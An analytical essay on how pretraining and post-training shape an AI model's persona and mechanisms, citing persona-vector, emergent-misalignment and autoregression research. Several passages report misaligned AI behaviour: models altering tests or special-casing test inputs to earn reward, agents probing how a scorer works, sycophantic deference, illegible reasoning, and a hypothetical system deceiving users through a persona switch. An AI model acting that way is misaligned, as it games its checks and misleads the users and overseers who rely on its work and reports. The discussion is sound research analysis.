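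*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether developers could prepare a good character by adding text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. On questions about the values its developers wanted, the resulting base model scored 52.1 per cent, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the models appeared only after further training had taught them to speak as that persona. Pretraining seems to have made the character available, and further training seems to have made the model behave like it, which is how Marks and colleagues propose the two stages work. Testing a base model's default behaviour can therefore miss much of what pretraining has contributed to the assistant.

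### Traits and roles inside the network

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested which ones affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

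Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Different kinds of bad training data activated different mixtures of these features, and none of the resulting patterns of behaviour corresponded to just one feature. If fine-tuning selects a persona, it seems to select a blend, which is closer to the formula's spread of probabilities than to a single villainous character.

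The method favours the persona account in one respect, because a dictionary learned from pretraining text has no entries for features that first appear in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders. The steering results are stronger evidence for that account, because steering with an irrelevant pretraining feature should not turn misalignment on and off.

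Later studies found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) examined four open models, in which steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features represent, but researchers would have to leave such stories out of pretraining to show that the stories created them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a pretrained model's activations could help predict which questions would receive misaligned answers after fine-tuning, so the result of fine-tuning depends partly on the pretrained model.

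Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction. Chen and co-workers did this in 2025 with persona vectors. Lambert explains that the method requires only a plain-language description of the trait, such as evil or sycophancy. A model answers questions both with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Steering with this vector can strengthen or weaken the trait. Marks and colleagues note that prompts and training data can both move a model along the same vectors, which suggests that fine-tuning on a trait resembles prompting for it in some ways.

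Persona vectors appear very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They used descriptions of a character called Alex because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions about itself. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these could still steer the finished assistant after instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

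The vector for evil reached its full effect early in pretraining, while the one for humour barely worked by the end. The directions also changed considerably, since the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. During post-training, direct preference optimization did most to weaken the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Their evidence supports this well for the four traits they studied in a small model. But an assistant is more than a few traits at different strengths, and a network could keep its old direction for evil while learning new conditions for activating it.

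*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Researchers could read the emotional content of a text as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of their post-trained versions, although post-training rearranged the models' representations of it. The paper calls this direct support for the persona selection model, but any account in which pretraining teaches a network about emotions would predict the same result.

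### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant stands among other characters by having three open models play 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters lay towards one end and professional ones towards the other, with the default persona almost at the professional extreme. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default persona's average activation and the average for all the roles.

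Steering a model along this axis changes how it identifies itself. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues then took the axis from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a meaning in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful humans. The researchers think post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

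This is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, because it concerns the Assistant itself and not just traits that any character might have. But it doesn't show that the base models already contained a complete Assistant. Post-training could have built most of the character, with a direction that favours helpful professionals as one part of it. That would fit Lu and colleagues' description of the Assistant as an amalgam of many archetypes.

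Post-training also holds the models to this character only loosely. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to their default position. They drifted away from it when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature, and they were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues counteracted this drift by preventing the activations from falling below a typical value along the axis. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without making the models worse at a set of standard tests. The Assistant looks more like a persona that post-training selected than the only character left in the network, because a conversation can move the models away from it.

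### Whose aims are they?

If the persona selection model is right, a finished assistant is still a predictor in an important sense. The network predicts what the Assistant would say next, as it once predicted what David would say. Wanting to finish the user's program or to avoid a swear word at the end of a joke is part of the Assistant's character. So the network could be predicting text while the character it predicts wants to help.

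The distinction is less clear when the character can act. Suppose a language model with access to a computer deletes some files because the Assistant would. The files are gone whether we attribute the goal to the network or to the character. The network has to represent the Assistant's goals to predict its actions, so these goals meet at least part of the definition of a proximate aim. The theory denies only that the network must have another aim behind them, including the aim of predicting well.

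We can look for such an aim in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, but left out the usual conversation format. The model treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued the file, much as a base model would. This is some evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its own goals everywhere, although such an agent might have no reason to care about a notebook.

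The result of another test fits less well with the view that post-trained models only predict. In a typical example, a user says that a coin flip will determine whether the model solves a probability problem or helps to poison a city's water, and the text breaks off just before the user reports the result. A good predictor of ordinary documents should give heads and tails about equal probability, and the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. The post-trained model gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side that led to the harmless task and 1 per cent to the other. The preference for harmless tasks appeared across 50 variations of the test.

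Here the model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues regard this as evidence against a purely predictive model, and they think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is just conditioning. The result doesn't show that the network is trying to get the task it prefers, since post-training may instead have made the Assistant's traits more likely in every speaker, or taught the network that conversations usually turn out as the Assistant would like.

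### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for how exhaustive their model is, but leave open whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's character could still be surprised by the system.

| Picture | Where the aims are | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters only | Yes |
| Router | In the characters, and in a simple mechanism that switches between them | Not always |
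| Masked shoggoth | In the network, which plays the Assistant for reasons of its own | No |

A popular cartoon depicts the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing the friendly assistant as a mask. The RLHF Book recounts a 2023 discussion in which one forum user asked why there should be a real identity under the masks, and another replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. The reply establishes only that there is machinery underneath, which everyone accepts. That machinery need not have goals of its own, just as an operating system can run programs that pursue goals without having any itself.

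Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with an example. Suppose a network can represent Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob honestly doesn't know, so the system deceives its users although none of its characters is dishonest. Examining the Assistant's character for dishonesty could miss the deception.

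They give two main reasons to expect that most of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from its persona. The first is that post-training may add little that is fundamentally new. The second is that a network that can already represent people pursuing goals can reuse this ability to produce the behaviour its trainers want. Training probably favours this over building a second such ability, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms.

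Both reasons could become weaker as developers do more post-training. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without a human character to base it on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights. A long enough run might do something similar in a language model, especially in work that no person in the pretraining text has done, such as directly operating hundreds of factories. Even so, Marks and colleagues had not found that their theory became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew considerably. They also point out that each new generation learns from text about earlier assistants, so the pretraining data may contain increasingly accurate descriptions of the character that post-training is meant to produce.

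Others expect reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually instead of creating a rival to it. The Assistant might at first gather information or impress people in order to be helpful, and later pursue those goals for their own sake. It would still be the only character, but it would resemble nobody in the pretraining text, and calling it a selected persona would explain less and less. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a humanlike persona in a superintelligence would not develop as a human being does, so its values could become quite different from those a human would end up with.

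### The dispute over new circuitry

An earlier exchange about "the void" concerned the same question. One critic thought that the simulator picture worked well for base models but was hard to apply to post-training. He wrote that a large amount of reinforcement learning creates new circuitry, though it had been tempting to see post-training as strengthening some circuits and weakening others. He accepted that post-training had once been short compared with pretraining, but said that this was no longer true. He also argued that a question about restaurants activates only circuits about restaurants.

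As published evidence for this, defenders of the essay cited an experiment in which a model learned, partly from documents, to exploit certain biases in reward models. Features that responded to descriptions of those biases also became active at the markers between conversation turns, and they helped cause the biased behaviour. The network had apparently associated what was in the documents with the character whose turn it was about to generate. The defenders also cited emergent misalignment, where training on one behaviour seems to change the whole character.

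This is good evidence that models represent the Assistant, and against the claim that their circuits concern only the subject at hand. It doesn't refute the claim about large amounts of reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning in these experiments was light compared with the training of a frontier reasoning model. But the critic gave no example of a circuit that reinforcement learning had built from scratch. One defender accepted that new structures would form, and asked how far they would be built from existing ones and whether a character learned early would affect what a model tries during later training.

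A model that starts reinforcement learning as a conscientious programmer may seldom try to cheat, which leaves little cheating for the rewards to reinforce. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that models without safety training developed substantially more emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning than models with it. Safety training made no clear difference when they instead fine-tuned models on written answers. The character a model starts with may therefore influence even circuitry that forms after pretraining.

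## Traces of the training stages in deployed assistants

Even without access to a frontier assistant's weights, outsiders can look for quirks that make little sense for its current work but are easy to explain by its training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare such quirks to human back pain. Walking upright strains a spine that evolved in four-legged animals to lie parallel to the ground.

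### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues predicted that a network that has learned which texts are probable would favour probable answers, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every message has exactly one correct decoding, and the method is the same whether or not the message makes sense.

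The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable version of each by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled that version to make an even less probable one.

| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

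GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the high-probability sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the low-probability ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a coded message $x$ and a possible decoding $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

For a perfect decoder, $P(x \mid y)$ is zero for every answer but one, so $P(y)$, the probability of the sentence in general, has no effect. A network's estimates are less exact, so several answers remain plausible and $P(y)$ can affect which one it chooses. For instance, GPT-4 decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Suppose the coded letters favoured "Annathon" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 100 times as common in text. The combined odds would favour "Annabeth" by 5 to 1. This explains the other mistake less well, since "Prophetic Users" isn't obviously a more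 likely phrase than "Copyright Users".

The paper claims only that improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. Its analysis leaves out post-training, although GPT-4 had undergone it. The result therefore shows that the effect remained after the post-training used at the time, but not whether post-training weakened or strengthened it.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same researchers tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers, the family that includes rot-13, still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

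The follow-up found a weaker effect for rare tasks. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 per cent against 100), but used far more tokens. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. They suggest that the model might be biased towards probable text as it writes each token, or might favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer, and that either could explain the remaining effects.

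Tests from 2025 give some support to the second possibility. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that GPT-4o could decode every ordinary English message encoded with a shift of three letters, but only 28 per cent of messages made of nonsense words. They think it had memorized the coded forms of common words, which would be a different trace of the training text. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, repeatedly expressed doubt about its decodings of nonsense because they weren't English, and reached its token limit without giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 expressed similar doubts about the one nonsense message Musawi and Lu gave it, but answered correctly. A human codebreaker would probably hesitate too, since most real messages make sense. *CipherBank* (2025) found that R1 and other models often got names wrong in two more complicated ciphers. We would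 expect this from McCoy and colleagues' account, because names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words.

The 2026 studies are on related questions, so they are less direct evidence about whether the effect persists. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave frontier models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no more than about 11 per cent in any of five obscure languages. GitHub had about 685,000 public repositories tagged as Python and 11 tagged as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. Rarity can't explain the whole gap, because the inventors of these languages deliberately made them difficult.

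The gap can also nearly disappear. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six coding agents on four of the same languages, and their scores on Shakespeare ranged from 2.5 to 100 per cent. As an agent, Kimi K2.5 solved 31 per cent of the problems in a language called Whitespace, after solving none for Sharma and Chopra. Metaprogramming means writing programs that write other programs, so the successful agents may have done much of the work in languages they knew well. GPT-4o could similarly have avoided its cipher mistakes by running code, since every Python function it wrote for Musawi and Lu worked. A deployed assistant that runs code may therefore hide a trace that remains in the network.

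Some errors don't follow the probability of the answer. A string of 300 identical letters is much more probable than 300 random ones, but *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models that accurately copied random strings failed on repeated characters. Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many characters, too few or none. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) conjectures that models find their place by searching the original for the last few characters they wrote, which doesn't work when every part looks the same. Matching contexts is useful for predicting documents with recurring phrases, so these errors may also be a trace of pretraining.

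*When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that, within one dataset, answers that a model gives higher probability are often more likely to be correct. This finding concerns the model's confidence in an answer given the question, whereas McCoy and colleagues varied how probable the sentence was on its own.

After reinforcement learning, o1 clearly still favored probable text, but that doesn't mean predicting text was its objective. If a document contains a coded message followed by its decoding, the correct decoding is also the correct prediction, so "Annabeth" was wrong as both. The bias also isn't specific to next-token prediction, since a network rewarded only for correct decodings would probably acquire it too if nearly all its practice messages were ordinary English.

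### Agreeing with the user

Preference training can make an answer return to forms that raters approve of, as with the clean punchline and the poems that drifted into rhyme. Users who tricked GPT-4 into starting an offensive joke reported that it often turned the joke into a lecture before the end. These observations are informal and date from 2024 or earlier, and Claude 3 often handled the poems differently. Base models trained on assistants' text may now do some of this too.

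Flattery and undue agreement are easier to derive from the objective. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent probability to its own answer and 10 per cent to the user's mistaken suggestion. If raters' preference for agreement raises the reward for the suggested answer by 0.3, then with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. The model would then agree with the user 69 per cent of the time.

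*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested this kind of deference on probability problems. The models averaged 96 per cent on standard exercises and 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones. Even the strongest models became noticeably less accurate when the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, and incorrect arguments written by other models seemed especially persuasive. The study measured deference rather than praise, so it provides little evidence about flattery in the ordinary sense.

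Pretraining could also produce deference, because a document that presents a confident argument usually goes on to accept it. Researchers could separate the two sources by testing the same model before and after preference training. They could also attribute a wrong argument to the user in one prompt and to a stranger in another. A model that had learned to please its raters should defer more to the user.

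### Scores and strange language

Coding models trained on checkable tasks sometimes earn the reward by altering the tests or by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Anthropic's work on models that had learned to cheat at programming shows that developers encounter this problem in practice. Models may also reason about how an answer will be graded, for example by guessing which cases a hidden test will cover. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

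Unusual language in chains of thought (the reasoning that models write before answering) is a different kind of trace. The forum post *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* describes arcane metaphors, heavily compressed sentences and text that barely resembles human language. The post reports tests of ten reasoning models and four others on graduate-level science questions. All the reasoning models except the six versions of Claude sometimes wrote illegible reasoning. Evaluators have also published reasoning from GPT-5 in which stray quotation marks replaced words and notes about training code contained remarks such as "Now sedation".

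A reward for the final answer doesn't directly reward readable reasoning, so the model's reasoning can drift away from the language it learned in pretraining. Some of this drift may be useful shorthand, and some may be a harmless by-product that training didn't penalize. Claude's results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cause it. Developers don't reward models for being hard to read, so illegible reasoning also shows that a training stage can leave traces that its objective doesn't specify.

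### Habit, aim or character

Suppose an assistant is asked for a function that sorts lists and writes one that works only for the three lists in the visible tests. This behavior has at least three possible explanations. The assistant may have a habit of fitting code to tests, which training strengthened because it often led to a reward. It may have a high score as its proximate aim and have worked out that this was an easy way to get one. Or the network may be writing as a character who cuts corners, because its training made such a character more probable.

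Undue agreement could be a habit, an attempt to win approval, or the manner of an obliging character. Turner's argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it makes the habit a serious possibility, and emergent misalignment does the same for the character. Reward helps produce the behaviour under each interpretation, so the behaviour alone can't show which is right. A trace of a training stage therefore isn't evidence that the stage's objective has become the system's aim.

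Researchers could tell the interpretations apart by changing the situation so that they lead to different behaviour.

| Change | Habit | Aim at a high score | Character who cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that a reviewer will score the code on unseen lists and ignore the tests | Still fits the code to the tests | Writes a general function | Probably cuts some other corner |
| Developers block the usual trick but leave an unfamiliar one | Seldom finds the new trick | Looks for it | Looks for it if the character is determined enough |
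| The prompt describes a scrupulous programmer | Changes little | Still cheats if it expects to gain | Mostly stops cheating |
| The model does unrelated work that nobody scores | Changes little | Has no reason to cheat | Shows carelessness or dishonesty there too |

No single test is conclusive. A model trained on thousands of scored tasks may acquire a habit as broad as "inspect whatever does the scoring", and would then find many unfamiliar tricks even if it did not aim at a high score. Telling the model that inspection will lower its score would help distinguish the habit from the aim, because a model that aimed at a high score should stop inspecting. The aim could also belong to the character the network is writing as, such as an ambitious programmer. In that case, the model should pursue scores less when it writes as somebody else, whereas an aim of the network's own should persist.

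To study why a model agrees too readily, researchers could tell it that the user gives the highest ratings to people who correct mistakes. A model seeking approval should then disagree more often, while one with a simple habit of agreeing should change less. A model playing an obliging character might also start to disagree, so the researchers would have to test it with other characters as well.

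A chain of thought that mentions the grader may not settle the question, because the model's answer may not depend on what it wrote. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning barely affected its performance. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found a similar pattern in most of the models it tested, but not in o4-mini, whose steps were necessary to its answers 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks. The paper attributes this difference to reinforcement learning, although companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to be sure.

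Researchers would therefore need to delete or rewrite the remarks about the grader and let the model continue. If a model that had been planning to fit its code to the tests then wrote a general function, that would show the remarks had contributed to the cheating. If it still cheated, the remarks might only have described a habit, or the model might have worked out the same plan again without writing it down.

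## Which stage explains a given mechanism?

Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation when an assistant fits its code to the visible tests, but the assistant couldn't have written any code without pretraining. People who credit a behaviour to one stage usually rely on one of four criteria: how much computation the stage used, how much information it supplied, whether it was the latest stage to select the mechanism, or whether the behaviour would disappear without it. These criteria can lead to different answers about the same mechanism. Three mechanisms from earlier sections are good test cases: the character count that predicts line breaks, the refusal of a dangerous request, and backtracking in a proof.

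### Computing

DeepSeek used about a twentieth as many GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning as for pretraining the underlying model. For the earliest reasoning models, the proportion may have been nearer to a hundredth. The proportion has since risen. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, and DeepSeek reported later that year that V3.2's post-training had used more than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Most frontier developers publish no comparable figures.

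The amount of computing each stage used is a sensible basis for guessing which stage produced a mechanism that nobody has examined. A stage that used very little had few opportunities to produce anything elaborate. But a stage's share of the computing also depends on the size of the other stages. If DeepSeek had pretrained for twice as long, R1's reinforcement learning would have fallen from about 5 to 2.6 per cent of the pretraining total, even if the reinforcement learning itself had been the same.

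The amount of computing used in a stage also doesn't measure how much the stage changes the model. In R1's training, a group of answers that all fail takes as much computing to generate as a group in which only some fail, but the model learns nothing from it.

A training budget also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning typically brings the same gain as a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of use. If he is right, much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from the length of its answers, although it had to learn in training to use that length well. The research organisation Epoch AI is more cautious in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which describes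 the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

### Information

We could credit a training stage by how much information it gives the network instead of by the resources it uses. Ord compares the stages in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a pretraining token can't supply more than that. It supplies less once the model has learned to predict well, because the next token is then usually predictable. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

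A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole answer. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 when it passes 90 per cent of the time and 0.08 at 99 per cent. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the reasoning in early training runs of this kind, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote around a million tokens, which would make the difference about three-million-fold.

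Some commentators count corrections to the model instead of bits. If pretraining corrects the model once per prediction and reinforcement learning once per thousand predictions, reinforcement learning would have to make up 99.9 per cent of all training for the two to correct the model equally often. By this measure, pretraining accounts for nearly everything in a model even when both stages use equal computing.

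One reply is that the reward still adjusts the probability of every token in the answer. A teacher who approves one of two essays conveys a single bit, but a student who then writes more like the approved essay may change their vocabulary, structure and argument. The approval only selects among details already in the essays, just as a reward in reinforcement learning selects among details in the model's own answers. A reward can therefore contain very little information in Ord's sense and still be very useful to a model that has already written a good answer.

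This reply explains how few bits can have large effects, but it also implies that pretraining is part of the explanation, because pretraining supplies the initial answers. Pretraining explains less as training goes on, because after many rounds the model is choosing among answers that its base model would almost never have written and that earlier rewards helped to produce.

Few bits may also be enough. Ten million graded answers could supply up to ten million bits, far fewer than the 30 trillion that ten trillion pretraining tokens would supply at 3 bits each. But ten million bits would hold more than two thousand programs of 4,358 bits, the length of the one Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to improve Olmo 3 32B at school maths. The pretraining total also includes a lot of information that no user will ever need, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's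 example).

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, that a model may not learn everything a signal contains, and that partial credit could raise the limit for rewards. He suggests that the shortage of information in rewards limits the range of abilities a model learns. Reinforcement learning can take one skill far beyond human ability, as it did with Go, but DeepMind's Go program couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining taught models many subjects at once, including fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics. As developers shift towards reinforcement learning, he expects fewer abilities to appear that nobody trained for. The information criterion suits this prediction, which concerns the model's abilities as a whole. It helps much less to explain a single mechanism, because the total number of bits doesn't show what those bits were about.

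### The latest selection

Biologists have a similar problem with traits whose use has changed. Feathers may have evolved for warmth before birds flew with them. In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word *exaptation* for a trait that natural selection didn't originally shape for its current use. They reserved "function" for what selection had built a trait to do, and called a later use an "effect". In 1994, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has recently maintained it. By his criterion, flight is a function of a pigeon's feathers regardless of why they first evolved, but is no longer a function of a kiwi's wings.

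In Gould and Vrba's terms, the function of an assistant's pretrained mechanism would be the role it played in prediction, and helping to answer users later would be an effect. By Godfrey-Smith's criterion, the mechanism would have a new function if post-training kept it because it helped with answers.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses selection to explain how a network trained on text could represent anything outside text. On this view, an internal state represents uranium if it carries information about uranium and training selected it for doing so. The information can arrive indirectly, as it does for most people, who have learned about uranium only from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting, such as stating facts. These terms concern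 what training selected a model to do, so a proximate function in their sense need not be a proximate aim.

A revised version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* uses direct preference optimization to illustrate the role of post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy, and developers train a model on the judges' choices. The training strengthens internal states that help the model write accurate answers. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, and when they fail to do so, the model misrepresents the world, even if its answer closely resembles ordinary text.

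One difficulty is that judges can only reward claims they believe. If they share a misconception about a battle, training will favour a state that tracks the misconception over one that tracks the battle. Where their beliefs are accurate, training favours neither state. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of tracking facts and perform it badly, but this assumes that the state has that function. A reward for code that runs avoids this problem, because whether code runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

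Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also give fine-tuning a special role. They argue that making an assertion requires outputs with descriptive functions, and that models that have only been pretrained lack them. Fine-tuning for correctness may supply these functions. They still deny that fine-tuned models can assert anything, because assertion is a social practice in which other participants must be able to sanction the speaker.

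Coelho Mollo and Millière are more willing to credit pretraining. Each situation can be described in a great many ways, so a network can store less by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and altering the network's record of the board changed its predictions. But in a 2026 summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward case and defend the argument from text prediction only tentatively.

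Their theory raises a question about the claim that an assistant's proximate function is plainly next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning selects for rewarded answers, not for accurate next-token predictions. If recent selection determines function, next-token prediction should stop being the assistant's proximate function as this training continues. If the whole training history counts, it remains one, alongside everything that later stages selected for. Either way, "plainly" is too strong for an assistant that has had a long reinforcement learning run.

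The recency criterion is also harder to apply to networks than to organisms. When selection stops maintaining an animal's trait, mutations tend to degrade it over many generations, whereas an unused weight in a network mostly stays the same. Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, so a mechanism can survive just as easily because training left it alone as because training selected for it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by slightly damaging a mechanism before post-training and checking whether the training repairs it. A KL penalty complicates the distinction because it rewards the model for preserving its earlier probabilities, at least on the training prompts.

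*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects training history as the basis of function. It proposes that a system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some task, whatever its training objective was. A component has a function if it contributes to that task, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and the microscopic mineral plates that made it durable served that purpose even though the builders knew nothing about them.

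The broad definition suits researchers who want to find out why a deployed assistant fails, since they need to know what a component contributes now. It also makes clear what it means for a component to malfunction. But people can want incompatible things from the same assistant. A fraudster may want it to write convincing lies, while its developer wants it to refuse. The component that triggers refusal serves the developer's purpose and obstructs the fraudster's. Specifying whose purpose matters solves the problem, but the answer then concerns people's purposes and no longer identifies a stage of training.

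### Leaving a stage out

The most direct test is to train a model without the stage and see whether the mechanism still appears. Small experiments can do this properly. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue removed nearly all examples of a setting from their pretraining data, reinforcement learning could no longer teach the model to solve problems in that setting, so the result depended on pretraining as well as on the rewards.

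Checking what disappears when a stage is removed doesn't show how to divide the credit between stages. In the experiment on odd and even strings by Tsilivis et al., removing the reinforcement learning would remove the whole improvement over chance. Removing the pretraining would almost certainly do the same, since the model would have no method to reinforce. Crediting each stage with everything that disappears without it would therefore count the improvement twice. Splitting the credit evenly would hide the difference between pretraining, which teaches the method, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model use it.

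The answer also depends on what replaces the missing stage. If developers omit preference optimization, they could release the instruction-tuned model unchanged or write more demonstrations that teach the same behaviour. A behaviour that disappears in one case may survive in the other. If two stages each teach a model to refuse, removing either one may change nothing, but that doesn't mean neither taught it.

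Distillation also makes the boundary of a stage uncertain. Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in a Llama model that was trained to imitate R1's solutions, without reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Leaving such a stage out of the Llama model's training would therefore change nothing, but leaving it out of R1's training would probably have removed much of the backtracking from the solutions the Llama model copied.

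### Three mechanisms

Each criterion gives an answer for the three mechanisms, though some answers are conjectures.

| Criterion | Tracking line breaks | Refusing a request | Backtracking in a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining; unclear where the stages are of similar size |
| Information | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Latest selection | Pretraining, or no recent selection | Instruction tuning or preference optimization | Reinforcement learning or distillation |
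| Leaving a stage out | Pretraining | Pretraining for the concepts, post-training for the usual response | Pretraining for the signal, later training for the response |

Comparing stages by computing or information gives nearly the same answer in every column because both measures describe a whole training run. By these measures, pretraining would also explain a tool-calling format that a developer invented last month. Someone could count only the information relevant to each mechanism, but they would first have to know what the mechanism needed.

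The criteria mostly agree that pretraining explains the line-break mechanism, except for a strict version of the recency criterion. If post-training hardly ever involves fixed-width text, then recent training hasn't selected for the character count, and under that version the count might have no current function even though it works perfectly. That seems a good reason to distinguish function from explanation.

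Pretraining doesn't explain every part of the counting mechanism either. Before pretraining, developers choose a vocabulary of tokens, typically with an algorithm that tries to encode text in few pieces. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) argues that this algorithm's objective also affects how a language model processes text. For example, to predict line breaks, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track the margin because of the documents it was trained on, but it has to add up token lengths because the tokenizer produces tokens of different lengths. A network that read one character at a time could count characters instead.

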